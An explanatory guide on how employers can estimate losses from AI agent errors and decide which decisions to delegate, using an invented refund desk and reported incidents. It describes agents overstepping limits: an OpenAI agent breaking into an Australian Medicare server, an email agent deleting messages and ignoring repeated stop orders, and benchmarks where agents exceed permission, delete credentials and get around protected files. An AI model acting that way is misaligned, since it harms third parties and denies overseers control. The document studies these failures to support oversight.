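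Any such filter depends on an accurate record of confirmed facts. Xie and colleagues built their record for the experiment, but the shop would have to maintain its own. If the record still contained the old returns policy, the filter would approve the fourteen-day deadline and send back every message with the correct thirty-day one. So someone at the shop has to update the record whenever the policy changes, before the agents handle the next claim.

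## Calculating the damage done before a person can stop it

Some errors will get past any test or filter, and an agent that acts in real time can keep repeating them until someone steps in. An employer can estimate the expected loss, L, as follows:

L = r × w × c × (n + d + s)

- r is the number of decisions the agent makes per hour.
- w is the share of those decisions that are wrong.
- c is the average cost of a wrong decision.
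- n, d and s are the hours people need to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent.

At the hypothetical refund desk, refunds average $80. The agent pays 600 an hour and the clerk pays 12. Suppose the manager takes four hours to notice a problem, then ten minutes to decide to stop the work and do so. The errors may be scattered across the usual 1% of refunds, or a misread rule may make 30% of them wrong.

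| Invented refund desk, stopped after 4 hours 10 minutes | Wrong refunds per hour | Loss per hour | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, scattered errors | 0.12 | $9.60 | $40 |
| Clerk, misread rule | 3.6 | $288 | $1,200 |
| Agent, scattered errors | 6 | $480 | $2,000 |
| Agent, misread rule | 180 | $14,400 | $60,000 |

The agent's misreading costs 50 times as much as the clerk's because the agent works 50 times as fast. The shop loses most of the money before anyone notices the error. Halving the four hours it takes to notice would save $28,800, compared with $1,200 for halving the ten minutes it takes to stop the agent, so this shop should improve its error detection before it pays for a faster off-switch.

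### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the agent's speed, error rate and cost per error as constant, but in practice they may change. If dishonest customers learn that the agent pays claims without photographs, more of them will send such claims, and the share of wrong refunds will rise. The shop can allow for this by calculating each hour's loss separately and adding the results.

The formula also counts every wrong refund as lost. If the invented shop recovered a quarter of the money, the misreading would cost it $45,000 instead of $60,000, plus the expense of collecting from customers. Losses to other people, such as customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, need a separate calculation.

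The four hours are an average, and some delays can be much longer. Suppose the manager notices nine out of ten misreadings after one hour, but the tenth starts just before a day off and runs for 31 hours. The average delay is still four hours and the average loss is still $60,000. But nine of the losses are $16,800 each and the tenth is $448,800, which might be more than the shop has in the bank.

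### Why systematic errors matter most

Scattered errors have separate causes, such as a mistyped amount in one claim and a misjudged photograph in another. They cost the hypothetical shop $480 an hour for as long as the agent runs. Stopping the agent would also stop the correct refunds, and the errors would return when it restarted. The shop should treat scattered errors as a running cost and decide before it starts the agent whether the agent is worth that cost.

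A systematic error has one cause that affects every similar claim. In four hours and ten minutes, the misread rule costs as much as scattered errors do in 125 hours. A quick response also helps more with a systematic error than with scattered ones, because someone can correct the rule and restart the agent. A high score on past claims is little assurance against this kind of error, since the agent may start misreading the rule only when the policy changes or someone edits the instructions.

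A large systematic error is fairly easy to find by sampling. Suppose the manager checks 20 random refunds every hour and stops the agent if three or more are wrong. If 30% of refunds are wrong, the manager will stop the agent after the first sample about 96% of the time. If only the usual 1% are wrong, the manager will stop it unnecessarily about once in 1,000 hours. These figures hold only if the manager reads every sampled claim carefully, which reviewers don't always do.

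Smaller systematic errors can cost more than larger ones because they last longer. If the misread rule spoils only 2% of refunds, on top of the usual 1%, the extra loss is $960 an hour. The hourly samples would take about 48 hours on average to reveal the error. By then the shop would have lost about $46,000. If nobody took samples and an accountant found the error at the end of a quarter, after 480 hours of work, the loss would be $460,800.

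### The intervention window

The intervention window is the time between an agent's error and the last moment at which stopping it would prevent the harm. If refunds clear at once, the window for each refund is zero, and the manager can only prevent later ones. If the payment company holds every refund for h hours, the manager can also cancel the wrong refunds made in the last h hours:

L = r × w × c × (n + d + s − h)

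The invented misreading would cost $45,600 with a one-hour hold and nothing with a hold of at least four hours and ten minutes, although honest customers would then wait longer for their money.

In all these examples, the shop loses money gradually, so a faster response saves some of it. The formula fails when a single action does all the damage. Suppose each decision by the invented agent has a one in 100 million chance of deleting the shop's order database, which would cost $500,000. That adds only $3 an hour to the expected loss, less than 1% of what scattered errors cost. But the agent makes 1.2 million decisions over 2,000 hours a year, so each year the shop has a 1.2% chance of a loss that might close it.

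Responding in four minutes instead of four hours wouldn't change that chance. An agent's deletion at the software company PocketOS took nine seconds, too fast for a person to notice and react. The shop also couldn't confirm that the chance is so small, because it would need to see about 300 million decisions, or 250 years of work, without a deletion. For actions like this, the shop has to require approval beforehand or take away the agent's access.

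### Noticing: the Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in September. According to the company's account in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI was running an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

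The agent had trouble finding the figure in published statistics and, while looking for it, found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company accepts that it had not authorised this access and that it should have handled its response better.

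Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from e-mails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | At most 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
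| From the e-mail to the agency's first look at it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| From the first look to confirmation of the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI found the breach only because it was reviewing billions of past runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The Australian government's systems had also failed to detect it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

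By August, it was too late to stop the agent from reading the files, because it had broken in on 19 June, at around four or five in the morning Australian time. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and someone watching the run might have stopped it then. The delay still mattered because other people could have found and used the same flaw until someone repaired it. Services Australia confirmed in September that the flaw existed.

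Telling the agency took longer than necessary. OpenAI e-mailed an inbox for public tips that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the e-mail.

OpenAI sent its e-mail a month after the discovery, but the e-mail was still incomplete. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials such as passwords and keys, but the company later said publicly that the agent had retrieved credentials. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

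When an agent harms outsiders, the employer should count both the time it takes to notice the harm and the time it takes to reach them. If the hypothetical refund agent sent customers' addresses to the wrong people, those customers couldn't protect themselves until the shop told them. The shop should find out in advance whom to contact at its bank and other partners, and check that someone there reads messages promptly.

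OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff for urgent review. If so, the company would have noticed far sooner than August, but this is its own judgement, made after the event. The agent could also have opened the first file before the alert came.

Some people accept a long noticing time on purpose. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who describes waking up to find that his agent has done eight hours of work. If the invented refund agent misread a rule just as its manager went to bed, it would lose $115,200 in eight hours.

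### Stopping: Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, noticed her agent's mistake within minutes but still struggled to stop the agent. She was using OpenClaw, which ran on a Mac mini at her home, to sort her email. She had asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces her account on his blog and describes her screenshot.

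Yue's arrangement with the agent had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which the software condenses an agent's record when it grows too long for the model. She said the agent lost her original instruction during compaction and started deleting messages.

At 6:00 p.m. a Meta AI director asked an AI agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, with a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent that it hadn't stopped until she killed all the processes on the machine.

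It is unclear how many e-mails Yue lost. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete e-mails. All the reports rely on Yue's own account, and the screenshot shows the commands but not the number of messages. Its time stamps show that roughly two minutes passed between her first order to stop and her last.

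At the rate the misreading was losing money, a two-minute delay in stopping the agent would cost the invented refund desk $480, far less than it lost in the four hours the manager took to notice. In an inbox, though, one command can delete many messages, so most of the damage can happen during even a short delay. An employer should therefore count how many records a single action can affect, as well as how many actions the agent takes per hour.

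Yue's order to stop and her instruction to ask first were both text for the agent to read, and neither blocked the delete command. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise was also just text and couldn't block a command either. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on how the agent interpreted a message.

The case also suggests that the invented shop should measure the time to stop by actually stopping its agent while it is handling a full day's claims, with the manager wherever they are likely to be, such as at home with a phone. Yue would have learned little from a test on a small batch, because her agent behaved well until its record grew too long.

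### Two cases from automated trading

Two cases from stock trading show how much the same delays cost when software acts much faster. The software in both followed fixed instructions and contained no language model.

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explains the cause in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). When Knight updated the program that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of its eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and orders meant for the new code switched it on.

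The old code no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight settled with the SEC for $12 million without admitting or denying the agency's findings (SEC, 2013).

Knight lost an average of about $115 a trade, not much more than an $80 refund. But the program made about 5.3 million trades an hour, so the losses came to over $10 million a minute. If someone had stopped it after five minutes, Knight would have lost about $51 million at that average rate.

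From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the old code, all before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Someone could have used that time, almost an hour and a half, to fix the fault before it did any damage.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy, and they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. While technicians looked for the cause, Knight stayed connected to the market and the program continued to send orders. Much of the loss therefore came after staff had noticed something was wrong and were working out what to do.

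A manager who suspects a serious error can often save money by stopping the agent before looking for the cause. Suppose an hour's pause costs the shop $150 in overtime and annoyed customers, while another hour of the agent misreading the rule costs $14,400. The shop should stop the agent whenever the chance of such a misreading is above about 1%.

The second case shows that even a very short stop may help. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, explained the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A trade-press summary, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, reports that a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500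 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, more buyers came forward and prices began to recover, even though the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. In slides on its preliminary findings, SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although one event can't show what would have happened without it.

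Drum (2010) found it frightening that events were no longer happening at human speeds. The five-second pause was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but it could still work because it gave other traders a moment to return without anyone having to understand the cause first.

### What carries over to language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually takes seconds or minutes to make a decision. Knight's program made about 1,500 trades a second, while the hypothetical refund agent pays one claim every six seconds. A person therefore has a better chance of stopping a single agent in time, but a company can lose that advantage by running many copies or by letting one command change thousands of records.

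Knight's problems with noticing and deciding apply more directly to AI agents. Staff who don't normally read automatic messages will miss a warning sent that way, whether it comes from a trading program or a refund agent. A manager who can see the total paid but not the limit or the reasons for the payments will need more time to decide whether to stop the agent.

Language-model agents are also less predictable. The faulty code at Knight made the same mistake over and over, and the growing positions gave a rough measure of the damage. When the agent in the Medicare case couldn't find the figure it was looking for, it went from reading published statistics to running commands on a government server. A count of its searches would not have shown how serious the problem had become.

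An employer therefore can't rely entirely on error rates and costs from past logs. The invented shop can use the formula for failures it expects, such as a misread policy. For failures it hasn't thought of, the shop should list everything the agent's tools and passwords allow the agent to do, and estimate what the worst of those actions would cost.

The five-second pause transfers least well from markets to the invented refund agent. In a market, a pause lets other people place orders that may steady the price. Pausing the agent only postpones the losses unless someone corrects the misread rule before it restarts. During the pause, someone also has to check for claims the agent left half finished, such as a refund it recorded but never paid.

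### When waiting costs more than the errors

Having a person approve every decision can also be expensive. At the usual 1% error rate, the invented agent's mistakes cost an average of $0.80 a claim. Suppose that approval would delay each refund by a day, and that one customer in 20 would respond by disputing the original charge with their bank, costing the shop $20. The delay would then cost an average of $1 a claim. Even if the reviewer caught every error, the shop would be $0.20 a claim worse off, before paying the reviewer.

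Misreadings can reverse this result. If the agent misread a rule once every 500 hours of work, at $60,000 each time, that would add $0.20 a claim and make the two arrangements equally expensive. With more frequent misreadings, approval would be cheaper, provided the reviewer caught them. Noticing misreadings sooner can justify delegating more. If the manager noticed them after one hour instead of four, each would cost $16,800, and the agent could have one every 140 hours before approval became the better choice.

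Delay can do more harm in computer security, where an intruder has more time to act while a warning waits for an analyst. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, told Goldman about agents that investigate such warnings as they arrive and decide which ones to pass to a person. He considers it serious both when the system blocks legitimate customers and when it lets an attacker in. He gives no figures for either mistake, so his example offers a reason not to wait but can't show that the agents do less damage than waiting.

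Knight relied on people to halt the program, and lost an average of more than $10 million a minute until they did. Suppose an automatic halt would have prevented the whole loss but also stopped trading needlessly on nine other days. It would still have saved money if each false halt cost less than about $51 million.

This is good evidence for letting software stop a fast system without waiting for a person. It is weaker evidence for delegating other decisions, because a halt is simple and people can reverse it by restarting the system. Knight's figure also comes from one extreme day, and it measures the cost of waiting but not the cost of false halts.

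The invented shop can measure its costs with and without approval. For a month, it could randomly pick half of its claims for approval, let the agent pay the rest directly, and compare the total cost of wrong refunds, disputes and staff time in each group. There may be no misreadings that month, so the shop should use the formula to estimate their cost and add it before deciding whether to require approval.

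## Choosing which decisions to hand over

A month's trial can show the invented shop whether approving ordinary refunds is worth the cost. But the clerk also makes decisions that are too rare or too harmful to test on real customers, such as paying very large claims, closing the accounts of suspected fraudsters and changing the refund policy. The shop should set the agent's authority separately for each kind of decision.

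### A procedure for sorting decisions

The shop should first list every action that the agent's tools allow, including those it doesn't intend to delegate. An agent that can edit customer records may be able to close an account even if its job is only to pay refunds. The shop then answers five questions about each action:

1. Can the shop undo it, and at what cost to everyone affected?
2. How much could one wrong decision cost?
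3. Is the intervention window longer than the time people need to notice an error and respond?
4. Can someone check whether the decision is correct, and how long does that take?
5. Who bears the loss if the decision is wrong?

Approving an action doesn't make it easier to undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself that depends on how the tool works and how practical it is to roll the action back. Reversibility also varies with the setting. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts a coding agent that saves its changes to a repository, where they are reversible, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process.

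*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) classes sending an external email and deleting a database as irreversible, but drafting an email and flagging a database entry as reversible. These examples suggest that an employer can often delegate the step just before an irreversible one, letting the agent draft or flag and leaving the sending or deleting to a person.

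Once it has the answers, the shop works through four rules and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the decision sets a rule for later decisions, and no fact could show whether that rule is right, a person makes it. The agent may gather information and draft options.
2. If one error could do harm that the shop could not repair or afford, or could seriously harm someone else, a person approves the action beforehand.
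3. If the intervention window is longer than the response time, the agent acts while a person watches.
4. Otherwise, the shop compares the cost of approval with the losses it would prevent.

For the fourth rule, approval is worthwhile if

w × c × q > a

Here w is the share of decisions that are wrong and c is the average cost of a wrong decision, both as in the loss formula; q is the share of errors the approver would catch, and a is the cost of approving one decision, including the delay. If the left side is smaller, the agent acts alone and someone checks a sample of its decisions afterwards.

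The cost comparison comes last because the risk of a rare disaster may barely change an average. The small chance of losing the order database adds little to the invented shop's expected loss, so the fourth rule alone would let the agent delete records without approval, but the second rule already prevents this.

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, including how much private information it requires and how much success depends on taste. They warn that for short, routine, low-stakes tasks, careful delegation may take more effort than the work is worth. The shop can therefore sort minor actions in groups. Their framework is a proposal, not an experimental result. Any such procedure can help an employer avoid overlooking something, but it is not a guarantee.

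### Four decisions at the refund desk

| Invented decision | Small refund | Large refund | Closing an account | Changing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | $80 for a kettle | $2,000 for garden furniture | The agent suspects fraud | The deadline falls from thirty days to fourteen |
| Can the shop undo it? | Only if the customer returns the money | Only if the customer returns the money | It can reopen the account, but the customer may have missed an order or left | It can restore the text, but must also reopen the refused claims |
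| Cost of one error | $80 | $2,000 | The customer's store credit and future business | $2,400 in refused claims every hour |
| Intervention window | None | None | None | Until the next claim, about six seconds |
| Can someone check it? | Yes, from the order and photographs | Yes, in about ten minutes | Often only after an investigation | No, it depends on what the shop wants |
| Who bears the loss? | The shop | The shop | The customer | Customers who claim after day fourteen |
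| Arrangement | The agent pays, and a manager checks a sample | A person approves | The agent freezes refunds, and a person decides on closure | A person decides |

Small refunds come under the fourth rule, because the delay alone costs more than the errors that approval could prevent. For large refunds, suppose that 3% are wrong, that an approver would catch 70% of the errors, and that each approval costs $6 ($5 of staff time and $1 for the delay). Approval then prevents an average loss of $42 on a $2,000 claim. It breaks even on a claim of about $286, so the shop's existing limit of $200 is slightly cautious. The 70% is the least certain of these numbers, because approvers don't always read what they approve.

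The limit should apply to the total paid to a customer over a period, such as a month. Otherwise the agent could pay a $2,000 claim as ten refunds of $200. If the payment company held large refunds for a day and a manager read the list of held refunds every afternoon, the third rule would apply, and the agent could issue large refunds itself.

Paying a claim and refusing one are also separate decisions, because a wrong refusal can cost the customer rather than the shop. A shop that lets the agent pay small claims on its own might still have a person review refusals, or at least give customers an easy way to reach a person.

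Closing an account comes under the second rule, but the shop can split the decision. The agent freezes new refunds on the account for two days, a step the shop can easily reverse, while a person reads the evidence. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which they call "contract-first decomposition". When a task's result is too subjective or expensive to verify, they suggest dividing the task until someone can verify each part.

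The policy change shows why the first rule is needed. If 5% of claims arrive after day fourteen, an agent that shortened the deadline would refuse 30 valid claims an hour, worth $2,400. It would also change the rule that limits its own payments. An agent that can edit the policy can expand what it is authorized to do without breaking a rule, so the principal should keep that power.

The shop should write the results down. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, requires a register of what the team has delegated, at what level, why, and how well it has gone. It warns that organisations under pressure to produce more keep raising the level of delegation, and recommends treating reductions as routine so that people can take a decision back without having to admit failure.

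The shop should also sort an action again whenever the agent's tools change. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, and these would lapse after such a change. A good record on one kind of decision is weak evidence about another. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The invented agent has no such strategy, but the shop can infer little from 10,000 correct $80 refunds about how it would handle a $2,000 claim.

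### What published autonomy scales measure

Several published scales offer employers a single number in place of these questions, but the scales measure different things, so the same agent can rank high on one and low on another.

Feng and colleagues rank an agent by how little it involves its user. If the invented agent paid small claims with nobody able to do more than read its logs and switch it off, it would be at their highest level. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much of the program's behaviour the model controls:

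| Level | What the model controls | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises a complaint |
| Router | Which of two paths the program takes | It sends a complaint to the refund or repair queue |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | It looks up an order |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | It handles a refund from start to finish |
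| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | It writes its own program for changing customer accounts |

The refund agent is only at the fourth level of this scale, even if nobody supervises it, because the shop's developers wrote all the tools it can use.

*Separating Capability from Permission* bases its levels on how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for an agent. At the second level the agent only advises, and at the third it acts under supervision. A shop could buy an agent capable of more and still permit it only to advise.

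*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has five tiers and considers what happens when the agent cannot continue. It notes that an agent that stops itself in a tested safe state may be less risky than one that hands over to an unreliable person. The tier alone therefore doesn't determine the risk, and the framework adds six other facts, including whether the action is reversible, how it affects customers and how many parties are involved. These resemble the questions in the sorting procedure. The framework also has a status for agents with no evidence of reliability. An organisation that finds such an agent must fix the gap, suspend the agent or document that it accepts a high risk. The shop could apply the same idea to its own list by giving the agent no authority over an action until someone has sorted it.

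### Three positions on delegation

One view is that people should let agents act and intervene only in exceptional cases. Anthropic supports this view with its study of how people use its agents. According to CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, which reproduces the company's findings, Claude Code's longest stretches of work without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Anthropic took the smooth growth across model releases as a sign that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Experienced users approve less and interrupt more than newcomers, and the company describes them as "intervening only when needed". Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the extra interruptions come during complex tasks. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026),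 a summary on a personal blog, says the company wants policymakers to focus on making intervention possible rather than on imposing rigid controls.

The argument is strongest where the user is an expert who watches the work and can undo it, as programmers often can. It shows what experienced users choose to do, but not whether their choices are safe. Anthropic also sells these agents.

Tomašev and colleagues would instead require approval for consequential actions. They would give a trusted agent standing permission for routine tasks that are reversible and not critical. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, they would grant access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, and would require human approval where appropriate. They want these controls mainly because an outsider can trick an agent with valid permissions into misusing them. They also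 want agents to stop and question a request that breaks no rule but looks ambiguous in context, because otherwise each agent in a chain may pass a harmful request on.

This position depends on someone recognising a consequential action in time. Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can do this reliably, even when told to ask first. A written list helps with actions the shop has thought of, such as closing an account, but not with others. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people who check long chains of reasoning become a bottleneck and miss errors.

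Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They examined how giving up human control affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. More autonomy brings both benefits and risks for efficiency and some other values, but it mainly adds risk for privacy, security and safety. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance.

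In 1980, American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This example supports keeping a person in charge of an irreversible decision that could do enormous harm, but it is much weaker evidence for doing so when a system's errors are small.

They also describe opposing views, including that fully autonomous systems could help scientists understand human intelligence or offset human error. Feng and colleagues add that a user may make results worse by intervening in work too complex for them to follow, and that careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world.

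These positions conflict less than they seem to. An employer could let an agent pay small refunds, require approval before it closes an account, and never let it write programs that alter customer records. Mitchell and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out the first two, since people decide which tools exist and can override the agent.

One disagreement concerns actions that take effect immediately and cannot be undone, such as closing accounts. Intervening only when something goes wrong offers no protection there, because the problem becomes visible only after the harm. An employer can accept this kind of oversight for reversible work and still reject it for irreversible actions.

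The other is whether better safeguards could ever justify full autonomy. Tomašev and colleagues include fully autonomous agents in their framework, provided that suitable safety mechanisms exist. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control however capable the system becomes. Lassiter and Bent report that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but it is unclear which agents qualify. Coding agents already write and run code, and whether they count as fully autonomous depends on whether their constraints hold. In the Medicare case, the constraints did not hold.

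### Why writing down the scope is not enough

All three positions assume that people can set limits for an agent. Employers usually do so in writing, but an agent may still exceed its instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with a test called AuthorizationBench.

The researchers began with 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its principal permitted. From each case they built a task with an instruction, completion criteria, and a list of actions that would exceed the agent's permission. In one task, the principal asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. In a test run, the agent posted sensitive code to the forum from the principal's account and then reported the correct fix. They made another 242 tasks by changing the setting, the pressure on the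 agent or the harm at stake, for a total of 286. They left the forbidden actions possible but made sure an agent could finish every task without them.

Each task was run with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent). These 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs. Agents went beyond their permission in 19.2% of the runs overall. The rate ranged from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst.

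| Comparison | Share of runs beyond permission |
|---|---|
| Agent completed the task | 19.1% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Exceeding permission would cause direct harm | 17.9% |
| Exceeding permission would cause no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Benign pressure | 23.5% |
| Malicious injection | 17.6% |
| Agent consulted the principal before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not consult the principal before finishing | 21.6% |

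Across the 24 configurations, how often an agent completed its tasks was uncorrelated with how often it exceeded its permission. GLM 5.3, for example, completed about 95% of its tasks but had the three highest rates of completing them by exceeding its permission. The invented shop's replay of past claims measures whether the agent reaches the right decisions, so the shop needs a separate test of whether the agent stays within its permission.

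The comparison of pressures used 87 matched pairs of tasks. In a malicious injection, someone plants instructions to exceed the agent's permission, or misleading text about what it may do. Benign pressures are the ordinary circumstances of work. An invented example is a polite customer at the refund desk who needs $450 by tonight, when the agent may pay only $200. With all four models and all three harnesses, agents exceeded their permission more often under benign pressure than under malicious injections, though not every difference was statistically significant. A shop that tests its agent only against malicious injections will therefore miss much of the problem.

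Zhang and colleagues found 40% lower odds of an agent exceeding its permission in runs where it consulted the principal first, after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This is a correlation, because agents chose when to ask and may have asked more often on tasks where the limit was easy to see. The principal was also a language model that answered whenever the agent asked and never widened the permission, whereas a busy manager might answer late or simply say yes.

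The researchers built the tasks from past failures and included something to tempt the agent, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday work. They may also have missed some overreach, because they counted only the actions they had listed in advance.

Stating the limits explicitly helps. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless requests, in about 7,500 runs. One request was to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of a company's passwords and keys. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products deleted the passwords and keys too.

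On a smaller set of 76 scenarios, they ran Claude Code with and without a paragraph setting out what the user had consented to.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overreach with the paragraph | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Explicit limits may help much less in general. When the researchers also varied factors such as the style of the request and the number of irrelevant files, they found that the limits reduced GLM-4.6's overreach by only 2.6 percentage points. They had picked the 76 scenarios by hand and regard the larger effect as an upper bound.

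The choice of product made more difference. Across the 500 requests, Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the others, about 75% against 70% to 74%, so asking doesn't seem to have prevented the work from getting done. But the products differ in other ways, and the figures for OpenHands leave out runs that hit a time limit. An employer should test the whole product it plans to use, because results for the underlying model may not carry over.

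Some agents break even an explicit rule. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three models continue 100 real coding sessions in which the next task required changing a protected file. With no written rule, the models got around the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. When the project's instructions prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did so, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In a separate test, where the user only asked questions, the three models made changes in 6% to 31% of sessions. An instruction can also be lost, as Summer Yue's was when the software condensed her agent's record.

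The invented shop can measure this with 50 made-up claims designed to make the agent pay more than $200, or close an account without approval. Even if the agent handles all 50 correctly, its true failure rate on such claims could be as high as 6%. If one real claim in 100 is similar, the agent handles six of them an hour and might exceed its permission about once every three hours. The shop should therefore write the limit down and also set it in the payment tool, so that enforcement doesn't depend on how the agent interprets its instructions.

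### What European law requires

The law limits which decisions an employer may delegate. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR applies to a shop outside the EU if it offers goods to people in the EU.

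The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

An $80 refund probably has no such significant effect. Closing an account might have one if the customer loses store credit or can no longer buy something they need, and closing a bank account almost certainly would. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an employer should check the version in force.

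An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. In the case behind the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

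The invented shop could have the same problem. If its agent gives each suspicious account a fraud score, and the clerk closes every account above 80 without reading the file, the score may count as the decision. The clerk needs the time, information and authority to disagree with the score, and the shop should record how often the clerk does.

The EU's AI Act has a separate rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

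- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every decision. Oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a person on the loop may sometimes be enough.

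These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will apply to systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The GDPR already applies.

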